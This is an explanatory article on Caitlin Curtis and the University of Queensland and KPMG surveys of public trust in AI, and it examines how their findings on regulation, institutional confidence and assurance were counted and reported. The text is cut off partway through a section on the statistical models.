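# Caitlin Curtis and the surveys of public trust in AI: what they conclude about regulation, assurance and institutions

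## Caitlin Curtis, the surveys and their recommendations

Caitlin Curtis researches artificial intelligence (AI), genetic data and the governance of both at the University of Queensland in Australia. Between 2020 and 2023 she co-wrote three survey reports on public trust in AI with Nicole Gillespie, a professor of management, Steve Lockey, a research fellow, and others, in partnership with the Australian arm of the accounting and consulting firm KPMG. From the answers, the researchers concluded that AI needs stronger regulation with independent oversight, and that organisations using AI should submit to outside checks. They also concluded that government and business should work with institutions the public trusts more, and that the public needs to be taught about AI.

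These conclusions rest on different kinds of evidence. Some come from asking people what they want, and some from asking how much confidence they have in institutions such as universities or technology companies. Others come from asking what people would do if an AI system carried a certificate, or from statistical models of which answers tend to go together. This matters because people can want a regulator without knowing whether one would work.

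### Curtis's background and her share of the work

Curtis trained in genomics. She has a doctorate from the University of South Florida, according to her University of Queensland staff profile, *Dr Caitlin Curtis*, and her earlier papers include work on the DNA of mummified sacred ibises from Egypt. She later trained in policy and communication, and the University of Queensland's biography of her describes how she turned to the social effects of technology, focusing on trust in AI and in genomics. In May 2024 she was a research fellow at the university's Centre for Policy Futures and its business school. She also teaches a course on responsible AI to business analytics students.

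Curtis wrote about both trust and regulation before she surveyed anyone about AI. In 2018 she was lead author of a journal article on protecting trust in medical genetics. That year she was also lead author of a piece in The Conversation, a news site for academic authors, and its headline was a call for legislation on genetic data. The University of Queensland lists both among her publications.

She is not first author of any of the main survey reports, so their findings should be credited to the group. Her own views are easier to identify in other work. She was lead author of a journal article on the risks of AI, discussed below, and of an October 2020 article in The Conversation, which presented Australians as having low trust in AI and wanting better regulation. She is the sole author of *Submission to the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), which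 she sent to an Australian parliamentary inquiry with a note that the opinions were hers and not necessarily the university's.

### Four surveys

| Survey | Respondents | When they answered | Authors, in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 Australian survey | 2,575 in Australia | 24 June to 21 July 2020 | Lockey, Gillespie, Curtis |
| Five-country study | 6,054 in the USA, Canada, Germany, the UK and Australia | 2020 | Gillespie, Lockey, Curtis |
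| 17-country study | 17,193 | September to October 2022 | Gillespie, Lockey, Curtis, Pool, Akbari |
| 47-country study | 48,340 | November 2024 to mid-January 2025 | Gillespie, Lockey, Ward, Macdade, Hassed |

Curtis did not co-author the 47-country study, which Gillespie and Lockey ran from the University of Melbourne. The study continues the series, though, and includes all 17 countries from the previous round. That round took place just before the release of ChatGPT, so the two surveys came before and after many people first knowingly used a chatbot.

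The researchers drew their respondents from online research panels, which are pools of people who have agreed to answer surveys, and matched each national sample to the population on age, gender and region. The samples could still differ from the population in other ways, and people who join online panels may well be more at ease with technology than people who don't. In *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lockey, Gillespie and Curtis, 2020), the share of respondents who had downloaded COVIDSafe, the Australian government's contact-tracing app, was within a percentage point of the share in a separate Australian National University survey, so the panel looked ordinary on at least this one act of sharing data with a digital system. For the largest survey, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reported slightly too few people over 65 in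 eight countries and a more urban sample than the general population in three.

Attitudes to AI depend heavily on what the AI is for, so the researchers asked about different uses. In 2020 they randomly assigned each respondent to one version of certain questions. Some people answered about AI in general. Others first read a short description of a system that helps doctors diagnose disease, helps managers decide on hiring and promotion, predicts for police where crime is likely, or recommends shares to buy. Because the assignment was random, differences between the groups reflect the use of AI rather than the kind of person answering. Support was 49% for the healthcare system and 34% for the one for managers. The 47-country study kept the method but dropped policing and investment and added generative AI, which produces text or other content on request.

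This was the only randomised comparison in the 2020 survey. Lockey and colleagues did not vary the laws or safeguards that respondents read about, so the experiment does not provide evidence for stronger regulation or outside checks. Each round questioned a new sample, so comparisons over time can show that a country's average moved, but not which people changed their minds.

### Who paid and who did the analysis

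KPMG helped fund the surveys throughout the series. Two grants supported the 17-country study, one attached to the KPMG Chair in Organisational Trust, which Gillespie held at the University of Queensland, and one from the Australian Government to the university's AI Collaboratory. The university's page on that study, *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, credits the university team with leading the design, conduct, analysis and reporting. KPMG International, KPMG Australia and the University of Melbourne funded the 47-country study, and Gillespie and colleagues describe their research as independent.

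The work was not divided quite as cleanly as that may suggest. The fifth author of the 17-country report, Ali Akbari, was KPMG Australia's lead for AI capability at the time of the 2020 survey, and *Trust in artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2023) does not list him among the university researchers. James Mabbott, a KPMG partner, said in the University of Queensland's *Trust issues* (2021) that the two sides came together to help organisations restore and strengthen trust. None of this shows that anyone distorted a result, but it does mean that the surveys began with the aim of building trust, and the recommendations reflect that aim.

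### What the surveys mean by trust

The researchers use a definition of trust that is standard in research on organisations and narrower than the everyday sense, which is roughly thinking well of something. They define trust in AI as a willingness to be vulnerable to an AI system, by relying on its output or sharing data with it, because one expects it to work well. The University of Queensland and KPMG tie that expectation to ability, humanity and integrity, and extend it to the people and organisations behind the system.

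Lockey and colleagues measured trust with eight questions about willingness to rely on an AI system or share information with it, answered on a seven-point scale from "completely unwilling" to "completely willing". For AI in general, 31% of Australians were willing, 39% were unwilling and 30% were neither. Separate questions covered whether AI deserves trust. Most respondents (56%) agreed that AI systems in general produce reliable, accurate output, but only a third agreed that they operate with integrity and humanity. So doubts in 2020 were typically more about whether AI's makers had designed it with the user's interests in mind than about whether it works.

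The middle group, who are "neither willing nor unwilling" to rely on AI, is large, and headlines have tended to count it as distrustful. The University of Queensland's *Australians lack trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a news release on the five-country study, reports that 72% of people "don't trust" AI. The Australian figures from 2020 get near that level only if the middle group is included, and the 72% probably includes it too. In the 2020 report's statistical model, the variable labelled "trust" is broader than the definition, because it combines willingness to rely on AI with the belief that AI is trustworthy. This makes the variable more similar to the beliefs that are supposed to explain it.

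### The recommendations

The 2020 report closes with three recommendations, and the five-country study has the same three.

The first is to meet the public's expectations of trustworthy AI. Lockey and colleagues asked about 40 practices, grouped under eight principles adapted mainly from the European Commission's 2019 guidelines and Australia's AI ethics principles. The principles cover accuracy and safety, privacy, human oversight, transparency, fairness, accountability, risk reduction, and AI literacy (knowing what AI is, when it is in use, and what its benefits and risks are). Respondents rated nearly all the practices as highly important. The researchers therefore advised organisations to run regular ethics reviews of their AI systems, both in-house and independent, and to show how their use of AI benefits society as well as their own finances. They also advised employers who automate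 jobs to give notice and offer retraining or redeployment.

The ratings suggest that organisations should not neglect any of the principles. But because between 83% and 91% of people called each one highly important, the ratings give little guidance on which to put first when two conflict, as transparency and privacy sometimes do.

The second recommendation is to strengthen the regulatory framework, with government and existing regulators in the lead and not industry alone. It also includes two proposals that do not require a law. One is for business and government to form partnerships on AI with universities, research bodies and defence organisations, the institutions in which Australians had the most confidence. The other is for organisations to adopt assurance mechanisms, which are checks or commitments that show responsible use, such as an ethics certificate or a code of conduct.

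Lockey and colleagues call for "regulatory and legal mechanisms that people believe protect them", which leaves unclear whether the aim is to protect people or to make them feel protected. People can feel safe under a law that does little, or be protected by one they have never heard of. This ambiguity affects much of what follows from the surveys, because they measured people's beliefs, and other kinds of research are needed to determine whether a given law makes AI safer.

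The third recommendation is to raise AI literacy through schools, public courses, and programmes that companies run for staff and customers. The researchers' model was Finland's Elements of AI, a free online course from the University of Helsinki. They gave three reasons. People who understand AI can take advantage of it while managing its risks, and they can contribute to public debate about it. The third reason was that Australians held strong views on regulating AI despite knowing little about it, and better education would help make those views well informed. This is a sensible argument for teaching people, but it implies that the opinions behind the second recommendation were not especially well informed in 2020.

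By 2023 the advice had taken a different form. In place of three recommendations, the 17-country study has four "pathways" to trust, each a group of factors that predicted trust in the researchers' statistical model:

- The institutional pathway consists of safeguards, regulations and laws that make AI use safe, together with confidence in government and companies to develop, use and govern AI.
- The motivational pathway consists of the benefits people see in AI.
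- The uncertainty reduction pathway consists of dealing with people's concerns about risk.
- The knowledge pathway consists of people's understanding of AI and their skill with digital technology.

The institutional pathway had the strongest link with trust, followed by the motivational pathway. The recommendations on regulation and literacy were almost unchanged from 2020, while the motivational pathway put more emphasis on persuading people that AI is useful. The drawback of replacing direct instructions, such as "strengthen regulation", with pathways is that each pathway rests on a correlation, so its advice holds only if changing the factor would change trust.

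### The "perfect storm" argument

Both sets of recommendations are meant to build trust, while the article Curtis led starts from the harm AI could do. *AI-deploying organizations are key to addressing 'perfect storm' of AI risks* (Curtis, Gillespie and Lockey, 2023), published in *AI and Ethics*, argues that five conditions have combined to raise the risk that AI harms society, much as several hidden weaknesses combined in the global financial crisis.

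1. AI systems are powerful and hard to see. Their workings are often opaque, and people may not know that a machine made a decision about them.
2. The public knows little about AI. In the five-country study only 62% had seen, read or heard anything about it, and while 75% used social media, 41% knew that it relies on AI.
3. Organisations are deploying AI fast. The share of companies using or piloting it rose from 44% in 2018 to 57% in 2020.
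4. Regulation fit for the purpose is lacking.
5. Principles and practice have drifted apart. Ethics frameworks for AI have multiplied, but many organisations do not know how to apply them.

Curtis and colleagues leave the conditions unranked because the danger lies in how they interact. Suppose a biased system screens people for credit. Those it rejects don't know it exists, so nobody complains. Fast deployment repeats the error across many more people, and no regulator is placed to catch it. The company's published ethics principles make it look as if somebody is dealing with the problem. Curtis and colleagues stress that an ethics framework nobody applies can be worse than none, since it signals that the risks are under control when often they are not.

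Curtis and colleagues support the usual remedies, regulation and public education, but think they will fall short. Law rarely keeps up with fast-moving technology, can take years to have full effect, and is poorly suited to rare cases that its drafters did not foresee. Education helps people ask better questions, but it cannot give them access to a system that runs inside a company or a government department. Organisations build and operate nearly all AI systems, so they are the ones who can find errors early, explain decisions and give people a way to contest them. Curtis and colleagues want this work to involve the whole organisation, not just its technical staff.

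Companies may see little reason to do any of this before the law obliges them to. Curtis and colleagues respond partly by appealing to self-interest, since regulation is coming and many respondents said that assurances would make them more willing to use AI. But they also concede that quick progress will need "the right policy levers". Their main example is the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, then still a proposal, under which organisations would have to demonstrate that high-risk systems meet trustworthy AI principles before selling them in Europe. They also point to companies' existing reporting on their environmental and social impact. The argument therefore relies more on regulation than its opening suggests. It is best read as a view that regulation should target the organisations that deploy AI, with voluntary action covering the years before the rules arrive.

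The evidence behind the five conditions is uneven. The survey supports the second condition well because it tested whether people could recognise AI in familiar products and did not just ask how informed they felt. For the fourth, it mostly shows that people doubt current safeguards, not that the safeguards fail, though the paper also cites criticism that regulation lags behind the technology. The claim that the conditions multiply one another is a reasoned model that nobody has measured, but it is plausible, especially the link between invisible systems and an unaware public.

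By then, Gillespie, Curtis and colleagues (2020) had already published guidance for organisations, *Achieving Trustworthy AI*. It set out a model for putting trustworthy AI into practice when, in their view, many organisations had barely begun. The foreword to the University of Queensland and KPMG's *Trust in artificial intelligence* (2023) describes its purpose as practical advice for organisations that want long-term value from AI. Gillespie and Curtis wrote the 2020 guidance with Rossana Bianchi, Ali Akbari and Rita Fentener van Vlissingen, who worked for KPMG and also advised on the 2020 Australian survey. Much the same small group therefore measured what the public expected of organisations and wrote the advice on how to meet those expectations.

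## Opinion questions: whether people want AI regulated and think it is

Every round of the surveys found that most people want AI regulated. The headline share was 96% in the 2020 Australian survey, 81% in the five-country study and 71% in the 17-country study. These figures do not show a fall in demand, because the researchers changed the question, the countries and the way they counted people with no firm view.

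### How the researchers counted support

In 2020 Lockey and colleagues gave Australians a list of possible regulators and asked them to tick all that applied. Only 4% ticked the box saying that regulation is not needed, and the other 96% were counted as wanting regulation. This count is generous because it includes people who ticked only "industry" and would let companies regulate themselves. It may also include people with no opinion, since the published list has no "don't know" box.

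| Survey | Headline | Who counts as wanting regulation |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 Australian survey | 96% | Everyone who did not tick "regulation is not needed" |
| Five-country study, without Australia | 81% | Apparently everyone who did not say regulation was unnecessary, including neutral answers |
| 17-country study | 71% | Only those who rejected the statement that regulation is not needed |

The way answers are counted makes a large difference to the American figures. The five-country study reported that 79% of Americans wanted regulation, which is everyone except the 21% who said it was not required. The 17-country study, in a like-for-like comparison with 2020, put the American share for that year at 57%. The 22-point difference is most likely people who gave a neutral answer.

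On that like-for-like basis, demand for regulation rose between 2020 and 2022, from 66% to 80% in the UK and from 57% to 66% in the USA. The headlines therefore give the wrong direction of change for both countries.

Demand for regulation then levelled off. In the 47-country study, Gillespie and colleagues found that 70% of people thought regulation necessary, 17% unnecessary, and 13% were unsure. In the 17 countries also surveyed in 2022, 71% thought it necessary both times. The wording was probably comparable. The report's chart gives the statement as "regulation is needed", but the average scores of 2.5 and 2.6 on a seven-point scale make sense only if respondents were again disagreeing with a negative statement.

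Demand for regulation stayed flat, which is a little surprising because ChatGPT came out between the two surveys and people's sense of the risks grew. Support also varied widely between countries, from 86% in Finland to 57% in the United Arab Emirates and 48% in India, the only country without a majority.

People can want AI regulated without disliking it. In the 2020 survey, 43% of Australians thought the benefits of AI in general outweighed the risks, and 26% thought the reverse. Only 4% said that regulation was unnecessary, so most of the 43% must have accepted some form of it.

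### What people want regulated

Legislators can do little with answers to a general question about regulation. Lockey and colleagues also asked how important it was for companies and governments to carefully manage each of 12 specific problems, from cyber attacks to bias in hiring. For each problem, between 90% and 97% of respondents said this was very or extremely important. These answers, like the ratings of trustworthy AI principles, are too uniform to help anyone set priorities.

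A second question about the same problems was more useful. It asked which were likely to affect large numbers of Australians within ten years. Fake online content was chosen by 70%, surveillance by 69%, data privacy by 69% and cyber attacks by 67%, but autonomous weapons by only 35%. The answers suggest that people were thinking mainly about their data and what they see online. However, the question measured likelihood, not severity, and a rare disaster may deserve a law more than a common nuisance does.

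Fake content was still a concern in the 47-country study, where 70% of people found it hard to trust information online because they could not tell whether it was real or AI-generated. More people wanted laws to prevent the spread of AI-generated misinformation (88%) than wanted AI regulated in general. Similar majorities wanted news and social media companies to check facts more thoroughly and make AI-generated content detectable.

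Some of the difference between 88% and 70% may be because people more readily support laws against a concrete harm than laws on a technology. The wording probably also raised the 88% figure, since "misinformation" already implies something bad and the statement did not mention possible drawbacks of such a law, such as lawful speech being taken down by mistake. None of the published questions on regulation asked people to accept drawbacks, such as slower or more expensive services, so the answers show how many people want regulation but very little about how strongly they want it.

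### Who should do the regulating

In 2020, 66% of Australians ticked government as a regulator, 60% co-regulation between industry and government, 59% existing regulators and 42% industry. Lockey and colleagues concluded that Australians expect "external, independent oversight". Industry came well behind the other options, which supports "external", but the answers are weaker evidence for "independent" because the list did not include a new regulator dedicated to AI.

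The researchers added one in the next round. Support for each option then looked like this:

| Who should regulate | Five-country study | 47-country study |
|---|---|---|
| International laws and regulation | not listed | 76% |
| Co-regulation | 59% | 71% |
| Government or existing regulators | 61% | 69% |
| Industry | 54% | 65% |
| Dedicated independent regulator | 62% | 64% |

The 17-country study falls between these two, with all four of its options at 64% to 70%.

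An independent regulator was narrowly the most popular option in the five-country study but narrowly the least popular in the 47-country study. Support for it hardly changed, while support for the other options rose more. The two surveys covered very different sets of countries, so this need not mean that anyone changed their mind.

The shares are all high because respondents could support every option. In the 47-country study, 64% supported an independent regulator and 65% supported regulation by industry, so at least 29% supported both. The two are compatible, since an industry can write technical standards while an outside body enforces the law. But majority support for one option doesn't mean most people prefer it to another. Asking respondents to rank the options would have shown which they preferred.

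Average ratings give some idea of preference, because they take account of how strongly people agreed. In the 17-country study, people in the UK, Australia, Germany and Finland rated independent oversight above regulation by industry. That supports the recommendation not to leave AI to industry alone, at least in those countries. In the 47-country study, fewer people opposed an independent regulator (15%) than opposed regulation by industry (18%). The independent regulator still came last on support because 21% were neutral, perhaps because few people have seen such a body at work.

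The press coverage was firmer than this. iTnews' *Better regulation needed to drive trust in AI* presented the 2023 report as a call for an independent regulator in Australia, and KPMG's James Mabbott told the outlet that people expected the country to have one. Most respondents supported an independent regulator, but they supported the alternatives by similar margins. The survey is therefore better evidence that Australians would accept an independent regulator than that they specifically wanted one.

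People can also want government to regulate AI without expecting it to do the job well, and many respondents had little confidence in their government on AI.

### The trust gap

The argument for stronger regulation also depends on the finding that people think current safeguards are inadequate. "Trust gap" here means the difference between the safeguards people expect and those they believe exist. Lockey and colleagues do not use the term in the 2020 report.

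The 2020 survey measured perceived safeguards with five statements, including that current rules are sufficient to control AI and that the law helps the respondent feel that using AI is safe. Depending on the statement, 25% to 32% of Australians agreed and 43% to 47% disagreed. Several of the statements are about feeling safe or comfortable, so a person could reject them out of general unease without having any view on the law.

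In the 17-country study, 39% of people thought safeguards were sufficient, 29% were neutral and 32% disagreed. Agreement ranged from 80% in India to 13% in Japan.

In the 17-country study, 71% wanted regulation and 61% were not convinced by the safeguards (the 32% who disagreed plus the 29% who were neutral). These totals come from separate questions and do not show how many people gave both answers, so they do not establish that most people want regulation and think they don't have it.

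The share of people who both want regulation and doubt the safeguards is between 32% and 61%, so it may or may not be a majority. It would be 32% if the two groups overlapped as little as possible (71 + 61 − 100), and 61% if everyone who doubted the safeguards also wanted regulation.

The range falls sharply if we leave out people who neither agreed nor disagreed that safeguards are sufficient, since they may not know. If we count only the 32% who disagreed, the overlap is between 3% and 32%. The real figure is probably well above the minimum, because people who think the rules are weak have more reason to want rules. But even the maximum is less than a third. The researchers could give the exact figure from their own data by reporting how many people gave both answers.

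The 47-country study gives a similar result. Gillespie and colleagues found that 43% of people considered current laws and safeguards adequate, 38% did not and 19% were neutral. Since 70% wanted regulation, the share who wanted it and also disagreed that current laws and safeguards were adequate must be between 8% and 38%, or between 27% and 57% if neutral respondents are included. The rise from 39% in the earlier survey to 43% does not show growing satisfaction, because the later survey added 30 countries. In the 17 countries surveyed both times, the average did not change, and the share calling regulation adequate fell slightly in nine.

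The gap is much clearer in some countries than the average suggests. In Finland, 86% wanted regulation and 57% disagreed that safeguards were adequate, so at least 43% held both views. In India, the overlap could be zero, because only 48% wanted regulation and 14% disagreed that safeguards were adequate. A recommendation to strengthen regulation because the public finds it lacking therefore has good support in Finland but very little in India.

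Australia's results are closer to Finland's. In the 47-country study, 30% of Australians thought safeguards were adequate and 56% disagreed. About the same share agreed in 2020, although the statements were slightly different then.

Gillespie and colleagues also asked whether there is already too much regulation of AI, which is closer to what a government needs to know. In advanced economies a plurality of 45% said no, while 20% said yes and 35% were neutral or didn't know. In emerging economies 38% said yes and 32% said no, with majorities saying yes in India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

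### How much people know about the law

Respondents in the 47-country study judged their country's AI laws, but 83% were not aware of any law, regulation or government policy that applied to AI there. Awareness ranged from 5% in the Czech Republic to 49% in China.

This makes the trust gap weaker evidence that the law itself is deficient, because some people who called safeguards inadequate may have assumed there were none. The country figures fit this explanation. Among advanced economies, awareness was highest in Norway, Estonia, Latvia, Singapore and Switzerland. In each of these countries, between 47% and 52% of people thought safeguards adequate, compared with 37% across all advanced economies. But countries also differ in other ways, including how much people trust the state, so the pattern does not show that learning about the law reassures people.

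Gillespie and colleagues suggest that low awareness partly reflects how new the rules are, and they recommend helping people understand which laws apply. That is reasonable, but it complicates the case for new legislation. If people doubt the safeguards because they don't know about them, another law they don't know about won't reduce their doubt.

### What governments did

Australia had no law specific to AI when the 17-country report came out. Mabbott told iTnews that several general laws could still apply, including those on privacy, competition, intellectual property and discrimination.

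In September 2024 the Australian government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings, including testing, human oversight, record-keeping and a way for people to challenge decisions. This was closer to what the researchers had recommended. The National AI Plan of December 2025 relied on existing laws and regulators instead of turning the guardrails into a separate set of binding rules. A few days before the plan, the government had announced an AI Safety Institute, an expert body to test and monitor advanced systems and advise regulators, with no power to enforce the law.

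Australian opinion on this approach is mixed. The plan relies on existing regulators, which had 59% support in 2020, but it also mostly keeps in place safeguards that 56% of Australians thought inadequate.

The European Union went further with a comprehensive law, the AI Act. The 17-country study had cited the Act as a test of its conclusions, because it would show whether such a law changes how safe people feel. The Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Bans on a few practices, such as social scoring, began on 2 February 2025, and duties for developers of general-purpose models followed that August. Most of the rules for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that are already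 regulated.

The 47-country study came too early to properly test the EU AI Act's effect on public opinion, because interviewing ended about two weeks before the first bans applied. It does show that passing the Act had done little for public opinion by then. The share of Germans who thought AI regulation adequate fell from 41% in 2022 to 31%, the largest drop among the countries surveyed both times, even though the EU had adopted the Act in between. Fewer than 17% of Germans knew of any law or policy on AI. They may have more to notice once the high-risk rules apply, because those rules cover decisions about jobs and loans.

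## Confidence ratings: which institutions people trust to govern AI

Besides asking who should regulate AI, the researchers asked how much confidence people had in different institutions to act in the public's best interest. They asked about developing and using AI, and about regulating and governing it. The possible answers ranged from no confidence to complete confidence, with "moderate" in the middle.

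### The Australian ranking in 2020

Lockey and colleagues found that Australians had the most confidence in universities and defence organisations for both jobs.

| Institution | High or complete confidence to develop and use AI | High or complete confidence to regulate and govern AI | At least moderate confidence to regulate and govern AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence organisations | 51% | 46% | 77% |
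| Universities and research institutions | 55% | 45% | 82% |
| Independent, government-funded bodies | not listed | 34% | 72% |
| Federal government | 28% | 32% | 68% |
| Existing regulators | not listed | 29% | 70% |
| Technology companies | 34% | 25% | 55% |
| Commercial organisations | 24% | 19% | 52% |

Respondents trusted defence organisations and universities about equally to govern AI, since a one-point difference means little in a sample of this size. They trusted the federal government much less, but more than technology companies and other commercial organisations, such as banks and retailers. This further supports not leaving AI to industry alone.

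People had less confidence in most institutions to govern AI than to use it, but the federal government was an exception. More people had high confidence in technology companies than in the government to use AI (34% against 28%), but more had high confidence in the government to govern it (32% against 25%). Just over 40% of people under 40 had high confidence in technology companies to develop and use AI, compared with just under 30% of older people.

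Lockey and colleagues suggest that companies score badly because of what people think motivates them. In the survey, 76% of Australians agreed that commercial organisations innovate with AI for financial gain, such as cutting labour costs, and only 35% agreed that they do so to benefit society. This is plausible but can't be the whole explanation, because most people also saw financial motives in government (67%) and non-profits (57%), and only 44% thought that either innovates to benefit society. The published results don't cover the motives of universities or the armed forces, so it is unclear whether people trust those institutions because they seem less interested in money.

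### How the headline figure rose

The summary of the 2020 survey put confidence in universities and defence organisations to govern AI at 45% to 46%, counting only people with high or complete confidence. The summaries of the five-country and 17-country studies also counted people with moderate confidence. Lockey and colleagues' web summary of the 17-country study gives 76% to 82% for the same institutions, without mentioning that this includes people with only moderate confidence.

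The 2020 summary left out moderate confidence, which is largely why confidence seems to have nearly doubled by the later summary. With moderate confidence included, the 2020 Australian figures would have been 77% for defence organisations and 82% for universities, almost the same as the later range.

Including people with moderate confidence makes the most difference to the results for companies. Only 19% of Australians had high confidence in commercial organisations to govern AI, but 52% had at least moderate confidence. In 2020, Lockey and colleagues supported their argument for government leadership by noting that most people had at least moderate confidence in the government to regulate AI, but most people had at least moderate confidence in technology companies too. The order of the institutions is similar on both counts, so the ranking is a safer finding than any claim about what "most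 people" trust.

The series also counts middle answers inconsistently. The headline that 72% of people "don't trust" AI probably includes those who were neither willing nor unwilling to rely on it, while the headline on universities counts people in the middle as confident. This is partly justified, because "moderate confidence" is a mildly positive answer and "neither" is not. Even so, part of the contrast between distrusted AI and trusted universities comes from how the middle answers were counted.

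### Differences between countries

Confidence in government varies widely between countries. In the 17-country study, 86% of people in China had high confidence in their government on AI, as did 70% in India and 60% in Singapore. In South Africa, the USA, Japan and the UK, about half lacked confidence in theirs. The figure for China could be too high, because some people there may have been reluctant to criticise the government in a survey.

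Confidence did not change between 2020 and 2022 in the countries surveyed in both years, even though demand for regulation rose in the UK and the USA.

The University of Melbourne and KPMG's 47-country study, *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), is only a partial update. It measured confidence in institutions to develop and use AI, but not to govern it. Its list included healthcare institutions but left out defence forces.

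| Institution | High confidence, advanced economies | High confidence, emerging economies |
|---|---|---|
| Universities and research institutions | 50% | 58% |
| Healthcare institutions | 41% | 47% |
| Big technology companies | 30% | 55% |
| Government | 26% | 39% |
| Commercial organisations | 23% | 39% |

People again had the most confidence in universities, although big technology companies were almost level with them in emerging economies. Government was rated below big technology companies in both advanced and emerging economies. In advanced economies, 42% of people had low confidence in their government to use AI well, compared with 36% for big technology companies. This doesn't mean people would prefer technology companies to govern AI. In the 2020 Australian survey, people also had more confidence in technology companies than in the federal government to use AI, but less confidence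 in them to govern it.

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation that had no part in the series, asked about regulation directly in early 2025. In *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI*, Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025) found that a median of 55% of adults across 25 countries trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. The median is the middle country's figure, so large countries count no more than small ones. The news site IT-Online reports that a median of 32% did not trust their country to do this, and that trust ranged from 89% in India to 22% in Greece.

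Pew's 55% combines people with "a lot of" trust and people with "some", according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025), so it is closer to the surveys' wider count. The nearest figures in the 47-country study are the 58% of people in advanced economies and 65% in emerging economies who had at least moderate confidence in their government to develop and use AI. The questions differ, but the results are broadly consistent. India was among the most confident countries in both surveys, and Greece was among the least.

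Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) reports medians of 53% who trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, 37% who trusted the USA and 27% who trusted China. These results also complicate the 47-country study's finding that international regulation is popular, because support may be much weaker once people know who is writing the rules.

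### What people are rating

People who trust a government more in general also tend strongly to have more confidence in it to govern AI. The correlation was 0.62 in the five-country study and 0.82 in the 17-country study, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Squaring these correlations shows that each answer statistically accounts for 38% of the variation in the other in the earlier study and 67% in the later one.

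This suggests that many people were rating the institution in general rather than its competence with AI. Most probably had little else to base a rating on, since few people know of any law or policy on AI in their country.

The later study added countries such as China and India, where confidence in government is much higher, and a wider spread of answers usually raises a correlation. The rise from 0.62 to 0.82 therefore probably doesn't mean that people came to rely more on their general view of government. Asking similar questions in the same survey can also raise a correlation, because some people tend to rate everything high or low.

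Pew's American results show a similar pattern. IT-Online reports that 54% of Republicans trusted their government to regulate AI, compared with 36% of Democrats. A Republican was president at the time, and both groups lived under the same federal laws. Some of the gap may reflect disagreement about policy, because people who think AI needs only light regulation could reasonably have been happier with the government's approach. But we would also expect a gap like this if people were rating whoever was in office.

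General trust does not fully explain the ratings. Australians rated technology companies above the federal government for one job and below it for the other, so they must have given some thought to the job. Still, if general trust matters as much as the correlations suggest, a government that passes a good AI law may not gain much public confidence from it, and it could lose confidence on AI through a scandal unrelated to AI.

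### Wanting government to regulate while doubting it

Lockey and colleagues acknowledge a difficulty for their own recommendation. Many Australians wanted government to regulate AI but were not confident that it could. In 2020, 66% chose government as a regulator, but only 32% had high confidence in the federal government to do it. At least 34% therefore wanted government regulation without high confidence in the federal government.

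The size of the problem depends on what counts as confidence. 68% of people had at least moderate confidence in the federal government, so everyone who wanted government regulation may have been in that group. The published figures don't show how many people wanted the government to regulate AI but had little or no confidence in it, which would be the more worrying group.

People can doubt their government and still consistently want it to regulate AI. Only governments can pass laws, and people may prefer a mediocre regulator to none, or to companies regulating themselves.

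The researchers' proposals include an independent regulator, which most people would accept, but the confidence ratings give this only modest support. In 2020, 34% of Australians had high confidence in independent, government-funded bodies to govern AI, two points more than for the federal government. Another 25% had little or no confidence in these bodies, compared with 30% for the government. The question was about such bodies in general, so a dedicated AI regulator with a good record might earn more confidence.

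The researchers also recommend rebuilding trust in institutions in general. This follows from the correlations, and it might do more for confidence than anything specific to AI. But it is a huge task that depends on things like the economy, public services and political conduct, which AI policy officials have little control over.

### Partnerships with universities and defence organisations

They also propose that companies and governments partner with the institutions people trust most. The University of Melbourne and KPMG report repeats the idea, specifically for partnerships with universities and research institutions to develop AI.

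Such partnerships could add expertise to a regulator but could not replace one. University researchers have the technical expertise to test AI systems, and they can publish what they find. But universities and armed forces have no general power to order a company to hand over its records, fine it or take its product off the market.

It is also unclear whether trust would transfer from a university to its partner. People may trust universities on AI partly because universities aren't selling it, and a university that earned fees from approving companies' products might lose some of that trust. The partnership could then damage the university's reputation more than it improves the company's.

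The institutions Australians rated in the 2020 survey included an "AI partnership", which the published report doesn't define but which probably means a body that brings companies and researchers together. Only 27% had high confidence in it to govern AI, close to the 25% for technology companies and well below the 45% for universities. However, 28% had little or no confidence in it, compared with 43% for technology companies. If respondents understood the term to mean such a body, a partnership may reduce distrust without leading many people to trust it.

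The case for involving defence organisations is weaker. People may trust the armed forces for their record of defending the country or responding to disasters, but that record has little to do with whether the military should oversee AI in hiring or lending. Military involvement could also worry people whose main concern about AI is surveillance.

The researchers work for universities and recommend that others work with universities, so they have an interest in this result. Their partnership with KPMG is an example of what they propose. Their interest is a reason to look for the same result in other research, though it doesn't explain why respondents rated universities highly.

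For its *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026), the polling company Morning Consult asked people, apparently in the USA, whether they trusted various groups to use AI responsibly. It scored each group by subtracting the percentage who said no from the percentage who said yes. Healthcare providers scored −1, schools and universities −3, AI companies −14, large technology companies −18 and the federal government −28.

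The ranking therefore holds even when university researchers don't run the survey, at least for using AI. But slightly more people distrusted universities than trusted them, so an AI system there would gain less trust from a university partnership than the "76–82%" figure implies. None of these surveys compared trust in the same AI system with and without a university partner. The researchers could make this comparison with the method they already use, by telling a random subset of respondents that a university had helped to develop or check the system.

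## Hypothetical questions and statistical models: whether safeguards, assurance and AI literacy would raise trust

The researchers expect stronger regulation, outside checks and public education to raise trust in AI. Asking people what they want, or whom they have confidence in, can't show whether these measures would do so, so the researchers rely on statistical models and on questions about what people would do if an AI system came with some form of assurance.

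### What the models found

Lockey and colleagues analysed the 2020 Australian survey using path analysis, which estimates the strength of assumed links between variables. In their model, people's beliefs about AI influence their trust in it, and trust influences their acceptance of AI. Because the method assumes the direction of these links, it can't show that beliefs lead to trust rather than the other way round.

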